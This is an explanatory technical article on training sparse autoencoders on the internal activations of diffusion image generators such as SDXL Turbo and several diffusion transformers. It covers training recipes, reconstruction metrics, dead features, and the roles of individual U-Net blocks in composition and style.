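# Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of diffusion image generators

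## What is a diffusion image generator, and what does a sparse autoencoder add to its study?

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. It starts from an array of random numbers and runs a neural network over that array, once or many times, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL and the more recent FLUX all work this way, and all take a written prompt that determines what the image shows. Anyone can download versions of these models and record every number that passes through them. It is much harder to tell what those numbers represent, because they result from training rather than from an engineer's design.

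Researchers can tackle that problem with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, far smaller network trained on the intermediate numbers (the activations) of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few learned patterns, called features. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as tiger stripes or spectacles. Researchers developed the method on language models and brought it to image generators in 2024.

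### From noise to image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. Running a large network on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, and most of the information in pixels is detail that nobody would notice. The design therefore starts with training an image autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into a small grid called the latent and whose decoder turns a latent back into a picture. The diffusion network does all its denoising on the latent. According to *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a 256×256 picture with three colour channels into a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

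To train the denoising network, engineers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix in random noise ε:

zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

Here t is the noise level. As t rises, αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows, until almost nothing of the picture is left. The network receives the noisy latent, the value of t and the picture's caption c, and training pushes its output ε_θ towards the noise that went in, by minimising the average of

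‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Generation then runs the process backwards.

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors.
2. The program draws a latent of pure noise.
3. The network predicts the noise in that latent. The prediction implies an estimate of the clean latent, (zₜ − σₜ ε_θ) / αₜ, which is poor while the noise is strong.
4. The program moves to a somewhat less noisy latent in line with the estimate, and goes back to step 3.
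5. When the noise is gone, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

Each run of steps 3 and 4 is one denoising step, and every denoising step uses the same network with the same weights. The original diffusion models needed 1,000 denoising steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that better numerical methods cut that to a few tens, but that using these methods with fewer than ten steps visibly damages the picture.

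Most many-step models in fact run the network twice per step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed this, and their trick begins in training: now and then they replace the caption with an empty placeholder ∅, so that one network learns to denoise with and without a description. During generation the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation of Peebles and Xie:

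ε̂ = ε_θ(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(zₜ, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅)]

With s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. If the unprompted prediction for one entry of the latent is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, then with s = 8 the guided value is 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.0. Raising s makes the images follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, so their w is s − 1, which often causes confusion when comparing settings. Anything that shifts both predictions equally cancels in the difference between them, so guidance does not amplify it. This matters when editing an image from inside the network.

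Few-step models generate an image in one to four denoising steps. SDXL Turbo, the few-step model that SAE researchers have used most, was trained with the method described in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023). The method retrains a copy of a finished diffusion model, called the student, at only four noise levels, including pure noise. One part of the student's loss comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the student's images from real ones. This part falls when the discriminator fails. For the other part, the researchers add noise to the student's image, denoise it with a frozen teacher model, and penalise the distance between the student's image and the teacher's.

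In their tests, the discriminator contributed far more than the teacher's loss. On FID, which measures the distance between sets of generated and real images (lower is better), the teacher's loss alone gave an unusable 315.6, the discriminator alone 20.8, and the two together 20.6. The retrained model also drops guidance, so a one-step image takes exactly one pass through the network. From the same starting noise, its one-step, two-step and four-step images keep roughly the same layout. One-step generation makes the model easier to study, because everything that turns noise into a picture happens in a single pass. For the same reason, results may not carry over to ordinary models, which spread the work over many steps.

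### The denoising network

Stable Diffusion and SDXL use a U-Net as the denoising network. The U-Net shrinks the grid in stages, processes it at a narrow bottleneck and enlarges it again. Skip connections carry finer information directly from the shrinking side to the enlarging side. SDXL's U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as in earlier Stable Diffusion versions, and most of the added parameters are in attention layers at the lower resolutions (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*).

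Those attention layers are where the prompt comes in. In cross-attention, every position in the image grid produces a query vector Q, and every piece of the encoded prompt produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: each position compares its query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A position where a sloth's face is forming can in this way draw heavily on the word "sloth" and hardly at all on "tuxedo".

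SDXL groups these layers into transformer blocks. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count eleven blocks in the U-Net and focus on the four whose removal changed the image most. These four are named by position, with down.2.1 on the shrinking side, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the enlarging side. Each has ten layers of self-attention (which passes information between positions), cross-attention and feed-forward computation. When SDXL Turbo makes an image, these blocks work on a grid of 16×16 positions, with a vector of 1,280 numbers at each.

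A block does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it:

D_out = D_in + T(D_in, c)

The running vector D is the residual stream, and the added term T, which equals D_out − D_in, is the block update. The residual stream contains the contributions of all earlier blocks, whereas the update contains only what one block added, so the update is the natural thing to study when asking what a particular block, such as up.0.1, does.

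FLUX is a diffusion transformer and has no U-Net. Peebles and Xie introduced this design, which cuts the latent into square patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a piece of a word. A 32×32 latent with patches of 2×2 gives 256 tokens. These pass through a plain stack of transformer layers (28 in their largest model, with a vector of 1,152 numbers for each token), and a final linear layer turns them into a noise prediction. The design beat the best U-Nets of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and Peebles and Xie concluded that diffusion models don't need the U-Net's shape to perform well.

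Their model took only class labels. Later designs added text, and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two ways of doing so: PixArt-α uses cross-attention, while MMDiT lets image and text tokens attend to each other jointly. The same paper treats the transformer as the successor to the U-Net in advanced models. FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, is several times the size of SDXL's U-Net. Because a transformer is a stack of near-identical layers, it lacks the bottleneck, two sides and changing resolutions that give interpretability researchers some idea where to look first in a U-Net.

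### Why single neurons are hard to read

One way to find out what a network represents is to take one neuron, meaning one number in an activation vector, and look at the images that make it large. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal result, a neuron that responds only to the colour red, say, or only to a curve facing left. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". It also describes an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of the much older GPT-2. Short explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases, under 2%. GPT-4's limits as an explainer may account for some of that failure, but probably not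 all of it.

The leading account of why this happens is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, a particular mixture of many neurons, and uses more directions than it has neurons. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Surkov and colleagues cite a result that guarantees at least exp(dε²/8) unit vectors with no dot product between any two above ε. For d = 1,280, the size of SDXL's vectors, and ε = 0.3, this is at least about 1.8 million directions.

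Because the directions overlap, each active concept leaks slightly into the others. This interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once. A mention of Michael Jordan, for example, activates "person" and "played basketball" but leaves nearly all of the network's other concepts inactive. A single neuron is the wrong unit of analysis because it takes part in many directions, and so seems to respond to many things.

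All this remains a hypothesis about large networks. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) calls it the core assumption underlying SAEs, and it seems right to treat it as an assumption. If it were badly wrong for image generators, we would expect SAEs to find features that make no sense to people or have no effect on the picture, which can be tested.

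### How the sparse autoencoder works

Like the image autoencoder described above, an SAE encodes its input and then reconstructs it. The image autoencoder compresses a picture into fewer numbers, whereas an SAE expands a vector of d numbers into a much longer list of n feature activations, nearly all of which must be zero.

Let h be one activation vector, for instance the block update at one position of the grid. The encoder computes the feature activations s:

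s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (h − b_pre) + b_act))

The decoder rebuilds the vector:

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, and b_pre and b_act are learned offsets. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second equation approximates the vector as a sum of at most k directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant.

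Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − h′‖², which alone would not make the activations sparse. Ideally, the loss would also penalise the number of nonzero activations, but gradient-based training cannot use a count because it does not change smoothly. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead, and Tinaz and colleagues note that this needed extra tricks to train stably. TopK needs no penalty because the researcher chooses k, the number of activations to keep.

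It does leave the problem of dead features. A feature that never makes the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, receives no correction from the loss and so never improves. Surkov and colleagues treat a feature as dead once it has stayed at zero for ten million training vectors, and, following earlier work on language models, they add an auxiliary term:

L = ‖h − h′‖² + α ‖h − h′_aux‖²

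The vector h′_aux is a reconstruction that uses only the 256 most strongly activated dead features, and α is 1/32. This gives the dead features a training signal, and the small α means it does little harm to the main reconstruction. Surkov and colleagues found no dead features at the end of training.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. The vectors have three dimensions, and the dictionary has four features, one more than the number of dimensions. The offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and k = 2. The vector to encode is h = (3.08, 3.94, 2.00).

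| Feature (invented label) | Direction | Dot product with h | Activation after TopK and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.00 | 5 |
| Lamplight | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2 |
| Shadow | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Metal | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.76 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The error is (0.08, −0.06, 0), with a squared length of 0.01, against 29.01 for h itself. With k = 1, the reconstruction would lose the lamplight and the squared error would rise to 4.01, so a smaller k makes the description simpler but less accurate. The example also has polysemantic neurons. The first number in the vector rises with both fur and shadow, so nobody could tell from that number alone which was present.

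Steering uses the same directions. To add three units of lamplight, we add 3 × (0, 0, 1) to h, which gives (3.08, 3.94, 5.00), and the generator continues from this new value.

In an image generator, the SAE runs separately at every position of the grid, so each feature has a map (16×16 for SDXL Turbo) of where in the picture it is active and how strongly. Language models have no close equivalent to this map. Laying it over the finished image shows whether a feature thought to represent fur is active where the fur is.

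### From language models to images

Surkov and colleagues trace the use of dictionary learning on transformer language models to 2021, when Zeyu Yun and co-authors learned one dictionary for all of a model's layers. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition gave the idea a clearer purpose, and later that year Lee Sharkey and two co-authors proposed using SAEs to separate superposed features. In 2023, two groups showed that this worked on real, though small, language models. A team at Anthropic decomposed neuron activations, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues decomposed the residual stream. By 2024, researchers were training SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The TopK recipe and the auxiliary loss come from the GPT-4 work.

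People who studied image generators had other methods by then. Some used the cross-attention layers to map which word in the prompt affected which region of the image. Others searched the U-Net's bottleneck for directions that change a face or a style. Many of these methods start from something the researcher already has in mind, such as a word in the prompt or an attribute to edit. The concept bottleneck model, a relative of the SAE, needs labelled examples of every concept. An SAE needs no labels. It learns several thousand features, and the researcher then examines them to find out what they represent, including things the researcher would not have thought to look for.

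In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) took the first step towards images by training an SAE on embeddings from CLIP rather than on activations inside the denoising network. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable vectors, or embeddings. The SAE had 163,840 features and was trained on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Daujotas changed individual features and passed each altered embedding to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that can generate from an image embedding. Some features represented dog breeds or times of day, and one represented there being two of something. A human reviewer judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 features visibly had the expected effect when increased.

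About 105,000 of the dictionary's features, nearly two thirds, were dead, and one reader suggested fixing this with TopK and a different encoder initialization. The SAE recovered 88% of the variance in the embeddings (a separate measure from the earlier 88%), but readers pointed out that this figure means little without the number of features active per image, which the post left out. Even a retrained SAE could not show where in the image or in which part of the generator anything happens, because a CLIP embedding is a single vector for a whole picture, fixed before denoising begins.

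In October 2024, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues released the first version of a study in which they trained SAEs on the updates of four transformer blocks inside SDXL Turbo. They call it the first investigation of SAEs for interpretability in text-to-image diffusion models. The claim looks fair if it is limited to the inside of the generator, and they list Daujotas's post among the closest earlier work. They chose SDXL Turbo largely for convenience, because it is fairly compact, needs few steps and has a small number of naturally separate parts. A later version of the study adds a first SAE for FLUX.

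## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on an image generator, and how much does it capture?

To train an SAE on an image generator, researchers run the already trained generator on many prompts, store the activations from one chosen place in the network, and fit the SAE to them. The generator's weights don't change, and researchers don't need to supply any photographs. Later papers have largely copied the procedure that Surkov and colleagues described in their SDXL Turbo study, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

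### The SDXL Turbo recipe

Surkov and colleagues took 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for pictures on the web, and had SDXL Turbo make one image from each in a single denoising step. At each of their four transformer blocks they stored the block update at every position of the 16×16 grid. For each block this gives

1,500,000 × 16 × 16 = 384,000,000 training vectors.

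Each block has its own SAE, shared across the block's 256 positions, so every image supplies 256 training examples to each SAE. A feature for fur has the same direction in the top left corner as in the bottom right. The SAE does not receive each vector's position as input, but some features are active only in a certain part of the picture, such as the right-hand side. SDXL Turbo adds no explicit code for position inside these blocks, but position can still be read from the blocks' inputs, where linear classifiers recovered it with 96% to 99% accuracy.

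The standard dictionary has 5,120 features, four times the length of the vector, and k = 10, so at most 10 features (0.2%) can be active at any one position. The encoder and decoder start from the same directions. After every training step, the program rescales each feature's direction to length one, so that a feature's activation alone gives the size of its contribution. One pass through the data takes 93,750 batches of 4,096 vectors each. The autoencoder's two weight matrices together hold about 13 million numbers, half a percent of the size of SDXL's U-Net.

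Surkov and colleagues chose k = 10 as a compromise between a short description and an accurate one. However, their editing tests use dictionaries with k = 160, which describe each position with sixteen times as many features, so findings from one kind of dictionary don't necessarily apply to the other.

### Where to attach the autoencoder

An SAE can only find what is present in the activations it receives, so the questions researchers can use it to answer depend largely on where in the image generator those activations are taken from.

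Surkov and colleagues chose the block update to learn what each block is responsible for. Tinaz and colleagues made the same choice in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 200,000 prompts and three blocks, including the bottleneck. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of block, timestep and guidance pass (with or without the prompt). They focused on the prompted pass because they expected its features to be easier to interpret. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) still uses block updates as input, and notes that the approach extends to many-step models if one collects the updates over several timesteps.

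Suppose one block puts a dog in the picture and a later block makes its coat brown. A dictionary trained on the later block's update might well have a feature for brown fur but none for dogs. Training on updates is therefore a good way to study what each block contributes, but it can miss other things the network represents at that point.

The residual stream is the better place to train a sparse autoencoder for an inventory of features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained on the residual stream of two diffusion transformers. But a feature found there could come from any earlier layer, and the stream also contains some very large, nearly constant values that cause problems in training.

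A third option is to train the SAE on the text encoder instead of the image network. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) did this in *Concept Steerers*, using the tenth of twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They chose the text encoder because a user can then name a concept in words and steer with the features those words activate, and because different generators often share a text encoder, so one SAE can serve several of them. But text activations, like the CLIP embeddings that Daujotas used, are fixed before denoising begins. They are therefore the same for two images made from the same prompt with different starting noise, however different the images look. An SAE trained on them can show only how the prompt is represented when it reaches the generator.

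### How much of the update comes back

The usual score for an SAE is explained variance:

1 − (variance of h − h′) / (variance of h)

where h is the original vector and h′ the reconstruction. A perfect copy scores 100%, and an SAE that returns the average vector every time scores 0% if the variance is measured around that average. Surkov and colleagues also put the reconstruction to work. For 100 random prompts they replaced a block's real update with the SAE's version, let the generator finish, and compared the picture with the original using LPIPS, where zero means identical. The table gives explained variance, with LPIPS in brackets.

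| k | Features | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 56.0% (0.34) | 43.4% (0.20) | 44.8% (0.23) | 50.3% (0.21) |
| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8% (0.30) | 50.8% (0.18) | 57.2% (0.20) | 59.5% (0.18) |
| 10 | 640 | 62.8% (0.29) | 51.5% (0.18) | 52.5% (0.19) | 58.7% (0.16) |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7% (0.26) | 58.8% (0.16) | 64.2% (0.16) | 67.1% (0.15) |
| 20 | 640 | 69.9% (0.23) | 60.0% (0.15) | 60.9% (0.15) | 66.7% (0.12) |
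| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8% (0.22) | 66.5% (0.13) | 70.6% (0.13) | 74.2% (0.11) |

With the standard settings, the SAE recovers between three fifths and three quarters of the variance from ten numbers per position (k = 10). Raising k or enlarging the dictionary helps in every block. For mid.0 and up.0.1, going from k = 10 to k = 20 helps about as much as making the dictionary eight times larger.

The 640-feature dictionary has only half as many features as the vector has numbers, yet it recovers 52% to 63% of the variance at k = 10. A dictionary with 4,480 more features recovers only 7 to 12 percentage points more, so a modest number of common patterns evidently accounts for much of the variance. The extra features can still be useful, because explained variance is a poor measure of how useful a rare pattern is. A pattern that appears in one image in a thousand hardly affects an average over all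 images, however clear its meaning.

In every row, down.2.1 has the highest explained variance but also the largest change in the picture, as measured by LPIPS. At k = 10 with 5,120 features, the average pixel changes by 65 out of a possible 765, compared with 40 for up.0.1. Surkov and colleagues describe the deviations as minor, which seems fairer for the other three blocks than for this one. A likely reason for the mismatch is that removing down.2.1 rearranges the whole composition, so an error there can move or resize an object, whereas an error in up.0.1 mostly alters colour and texture. Explained variance measures the size of an error but not how later layers process it.

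These errors also explain how researchers edit images with an SAE. The obvious method would be to encode the update, change one feature's activation and decode the result. Write e for the reconstruction error h − h′, and suppose we want to add an amount a of a feature with direction f. Encoding and decoding gives

h′ + a f = h − e + a f

so the picture changes because of the feature and also because e has gone missing. In down.2.1, that second change alone has an LPIPS of 0.26. Surkov and colleagues instead add the direction to the original update, which gives h + a f and leaves e in place. With a set to zero, the image comes out exactly as before.

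This is sensible for editing, but a successful edit is no evidence that the dictionary is complete, because the generator still has everything the SAE failed to capture. An edit tests whether one direction does what its label suggests. The substitution test is needed to measure how much the whole dictionary leaves out.

### 150 dictionaries for two diffusion transformers

Four blocks of one U-Net can't show how much depends on the training choices. Xu and colleagues varied those choices systematically. They used two one-step diffusion transformers of 0.6 billion parameters each, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and trained on the residual stream after five layers (numbers 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26). At each layer they tried three families of SAE:

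- TopK, with k = 64.
- L1, the older kind that penalises the sum of the activations.
- JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for every feature and sets activations below it to zero.

Each family was trained with five ways of treating the input, which makes 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 150 dictionaries. Each dictionary has 18,432 features, sixteen times the 1,152 numbers in an activation vector, and was trained for 100,000 steps on activations from 475,000 prompts.

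Besides explained variance, Xu and colleagues measured utilisation and evidence coverage. Utilisation is the share of features active at least once in the last 256,000 training vectors. Evidence coverage is the share of features, in a random sample of 184, that are active somewhere in at least 64 of 1,000 test images, which is enough images for a person or a program to judge what a feature responds to.

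One TopK dictionary, trained at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt on unmodified inputs, explained 99.97% of the variance but used 1.5% of its features, about 276. Only one of the 184 sampled features passed the coverage test. Because 64 features are active at every position, those in use are each active at nearly a quarter of all positions on average. Features that common seem unlikely to represent particular objects or materials.

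Both measures are strict. Surkov and colleagues reported no dead features, but they used a window about forty times as long, so their result does not directly contradict a low utilisation here. A working feature for violins could still appear in fewer than 64 of 1,000 images. When Xu and colleagues searched 10,000 images, the share of features with enough examples in the uncentred TopK dictionary at Nitro's layer 14 rose from an estimated 40% to 67%. Strictness alone hardly explains a figure of 1.5%, though, since other dictionaries in the same experiment reached 100% on the same measure.

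### How a useless dictionary can score 99.97%

Xu and colleagues compute a single variance over all the numbers, pooled across positions and across the 1,152 channels (the separate entries of the vector). If one channel is always very high and the rest stay near zero, the gap between them counts as variance, even though it is the same in every image.

In an artificial example, one channel is always 1,000 and the other 1,151 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled variance is about 868, and the channels that vary contribute only about 1 of that. An SAE that always returned the mean vector would score 1 − 1/868, or 99.9%, even though its output contained no information about any particular image.

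Real diffusion transformers show a somewhat similar pattern. Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, found that in PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and FLUX, a few fixed channels are more than 100 times larger than the rest at every image position. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, one channel averages −44.5 and varies by only 0.5 across the picture, while the median magnitude over all channels is 0.21. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that these values hardly depend on the prompt and grow as the noise level falls. A one-step generator runs at only one noise level, which removes their main source of variation. Xu and colleagues did not trace the cause of their 99.97%, but such an offset is the most plausible explanation.

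Image quality depends on the large channels. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) set the largest channels to zero in five generators, including FLUX and SANA 1.5, and image quality collapsed. Zeroing the same number of the smallest channels did little. They also sorted the image positions of one FLUX model into two groups using only the twelve largest channels. The groups matched the outline of the main subject with an IoU of about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the smallest channels. This seems to conflict with the finding of Gan and colleagues that the large channels hold little local information. Part of the disagreement may arise because Gan and colleagues looked at the one or two most extreme channels, while Turri and colleagues looked at twelve. Either way, an SAE has to reproduce these channels without using its whole dictionary on them.

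### Why so few features survive, and what centring changes

The same offset can disable most of a dictionary before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how. Let μ be the average activation vector and w a feature's encoder weights. Leaving aside the learned offsets, which start at zero, the number that decides whether the feature is active is

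w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the image. When μ is large, the first term is much larger than the second. A feature whose weights point away from μ then has a negative value on every input, which ReLU sets to zero. Among the features whose weights point towards μ, the same k have the highest values on every input, so TopK always discards the others.

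Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For TopK, the share of features that are dead at the start is roughly

Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of features, and C is about 4.3 for a sample of 100,000 vectors. With k = 64 and n = 18,432, as in D-Scope, t is 2.7, and a γ of 5 would already leave about 97% of the features dead. In the limit only 64 features survive, or 0.35%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language models to protein models, the ranking by γ agreed closely with the ranking by dead features (a rank correlation of 0.89).

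Training can slowly revive features whose values are always negative, but only as the SAE's learned offset moves towards μ, which takes longer when μ is larger. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. The auxiliary loss described earlier doesn't revive them, because the version Simon and colleagues tested also applies ReLU first and so gives no training signal to features with negative values.

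Centring avoids the wait by computing the average activation vector in advance and using it as the starting value of the offset that the SAE subtracts from its input. This removes the constant term and gives every feature a chance of being active from the start. Xu and colleagues tried centring with the mean and with the geometric median, an average less sensitive to extreme vectors, and utilisation rose in every matched comparison. The table shows their TopK dictionaries without centring and with mean centring.

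| Generator | Layer | Explained variance | Utilisation | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 2 | 99.56% → 99.58% | 17.7% → 35.0% | 12.0% → 18.5% |
| SANA-Sprint | 14 | 96.35% → 96.49% | 78.2% → 99.8% | 45.7% → 75.0% |
| SANA-Sprint | 26 | 85.27% → 85.37% | 97.8% → 100% | 98.9% → 99.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 2 | 99.97% → 99.97% | 1.5% → 7.4% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 14 | 97.21% → 97.31% | 65.5% → 95.5% | 39.7% → 52.2% |
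| Nitro-1-PixArt | 26 | 94.28% → 94.50% | 56.3% → 100% | 65.2% → 99.5% |

Explained variance depends little on how much of the dictionary is in use. At layer 26 of Nitro-1-PixArt, centring brought more than two fifths of the dictionary into use but changed explained variance by only a fifth of a percentage point.

The two remaining input settings rescale the vectors without removing the offset. RMS normalisation divides every value by the same constant. LayerNorm subtracts each vector's mean across its channels, so an outsized channel stands out as much as before. Utilisation at Nitro's layer 2 stayed below 2% with either setting.

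Centring did not fix Nitro's layer 2 either, where utilisation reached only 7.4%. Simon and colleagues describe a second cause of dead features that could explain this. In the genomic model Evo 1, four directions out of 4,096 hold 99% of the variance, so only features aligned with those four ever reach the top k, and 58% of the dictionary was still dead after centring and training. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction varies equally, fixed the problem. Nitro's layer 2 may have similarly concentrated variance, but this is a guess, since Xu and colleagues report neither γ nor the spread of variance across directions.

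These problems don't seem to have affected the SDXL Turbo dictionaries. The reason may be that SDXL Turbo is a U-Net, since Gan and colleagues saw no outsized channels in Stable Diffusion 2.1, another U-Net. It could also be that the dictionaries were trained on block updates, which leave out any offset already in the stream.

### What the score leaves out

One might hope to fix explained variance by subtracting each channel's own mean before computing it, so that constant offsets no longer count. That helps, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show in language models that it isn't enough. There, the huge values appear at some words and not at others, so they do vary, and they can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly. If the direction's share of the variance is w₁, then

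unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w₁)

One SAE for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Nobody has published the second figure for the D-Scope dictionaries. If 99.9% of the variance at Nitro's layer 2 lay along one direction, a score of 99.97% would leave 30% of the remaining 0.1% unexplained.

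Delisle and Tan also retrained their SAEs from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run. Xu and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries only once, so it is unknown whether a second run would produce similar features. They note that Shabalin, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, had already found high explained variance together with many inactive features in FLUX.

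Explained variance is a consistently misleading guide to choosing a layer. D-Scope has 30 matched pairs of dictionaries from layers 2 and 26. Layer 26 had lower explained variance and higher utilisation in all 30 pairs, and its evidence coverage was higher in 29 and equal in the other. Explained variance can also mislead when compared between studies. The 73.7% for down.2.1 and the 99.97% for Nitro's layer 2 refer to different signals, with different values of k, and the down.2.1 dictionary has far more working features despite its lower score.

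The choice of SAE family raises a similar problem. At layer 26 of SANA-Sprint, with mean centring, JumpReLU explained 92.7% of the variance and TopK 85.4%. But JumpReLU had an average of 222 features active per vector, compared with 64 for TopK, and it used under 6% of its features, while TopK used all of them. Xu and colleagues had tuned JumpReLU and L1 towards 64 to 100 active features in short trial runs, but the full runs drifted away from that target, so part of JumpReLU's lead reflects a less sparse description. Over both generators and all five layers, the median evidence coverage was 75% for mean-centred TopK and 6% for mean-centred JumpReLU. When Xu and colleagues steered images with the layer-14 dictionaries, the three with the fewest usable features worked worst, although beyond a certain point more usable features did not reliably help.

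## Which transformer blocks carry composition, detail and style?

The four SDXL Turbo dictionaries contain noticeably different kinds of feature. To explain this, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, the first version of their study, that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds local detail, and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style. They could not identify a clear role for mid.0. The evidence is fairly good for up.0.0 and up.0.1, the two blocks on the upsampling side of the U-Net, but mixed for down.2.1, partly because "composition" can mean several things.

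### Removing one block at a time

To choose among the eleven transformer blocks in the U-Net, Surkov and colleagues ran a test that needs no SAE. They left out one block's update at a time, so that the residual stream passed through that block unchanged, and compared the resulting picture with the normal one. They used five prompts, including an astronaut riding a pig on the moon and a subway train with frogs on its seats.

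Four blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects when left out, especially down.2.1 and up.0.1. Without down.2.1, objects changed size and orientation and the framing shifted. Without up.0.1, the image lost most of its colour and texture. Leaving out up.0.0 removed small details but kept the overall composition mostly intact. Leaving out mid.0 made subtle differences that the researchers found hard to describe.

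Surkov and colleagues chose the blocks by eye from a handful of pictures, without a score. Removing one block at a time can also miss a function that two blocks share. If either of two blocks can put a collar on a dog, removing just one changes little, so the seven blocks they set aside may matter more than the test suggests. The test could also overstate a block's importance. After a removal, the later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and some of the damage may come from that rather than from losing what the block normally adds.

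### The professor sloth, block by block

The main example uses a prompt for a film-like picture of a "professor sloth" in a tuxedo at a barbecue. For each block, Surkov and colleagues took the five features with the highest average activation and edited them in two ways.

One edit strengthens or weakens a feature where it is already active:

new update = update + β · s · f

Here s is the feature's activation at a position and f is its direction. Setting β = −1 cancels the feature's contribution. The sloth pictures "remove" a feature with β = −6, which goes well beyond cancelling it and leaves it at −5 times its original strength, a value that the SAE's ReLU cannot output. Setting β = 6 makes the feature seven times its original strength.

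The other edit starts from an empty prompt and replaces the block's whole update with a single feature:

D_out = D_in + γ · k · μ · f

The number μ is the feature's average activation when it is active, and the factor k = 10 compensates for the nine other features that would normally be active too. The adjustable factor γ is usually 1. Without any edit, the empty prompt gave something like a green and brown painting of nature, so anything a feature adds is easy to see.

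In down.2.1, the most active features correspond to things in the scene. Weakening feature 1674 removes the chains of lights behind the sloth, and weakening 4608 removes the umbrellas and tents. Feature 4539 corresponds to the sloth's face, which looks like 3D animation, and weakening it removes that face. Weakening 4751, the tuxedo feature, gives the sloth a different kind of suit. Strengthening these features makes the same things more distinct. Feature 2881 is harder to label. It is active on the suit, but the images that activate it most show costumed characters in festive scenes, so it seems to represent something like "dressed up for a party". With an empty prompt, down.2.1 features often produce a recognisable picture of related things.

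The up.0.1 features change how a region looks but mostly keep its contents the same. Strengthening and weakening a feature often have opposite effects. Feature 3936 makes its region bluer in one direction and more orange in the other, while features 500 and 2727 swap light and shadow. The rest of the picture hardly changes. On the empty prompt, these features produce texture-like images. Feature 4955, also in up.0.1, illustrates the difference from down.2.1. Its strongest examples include an African wild dog, a woman in a leopard-print top and an animal-print ottoman, which share a pattern but are quite different objects.

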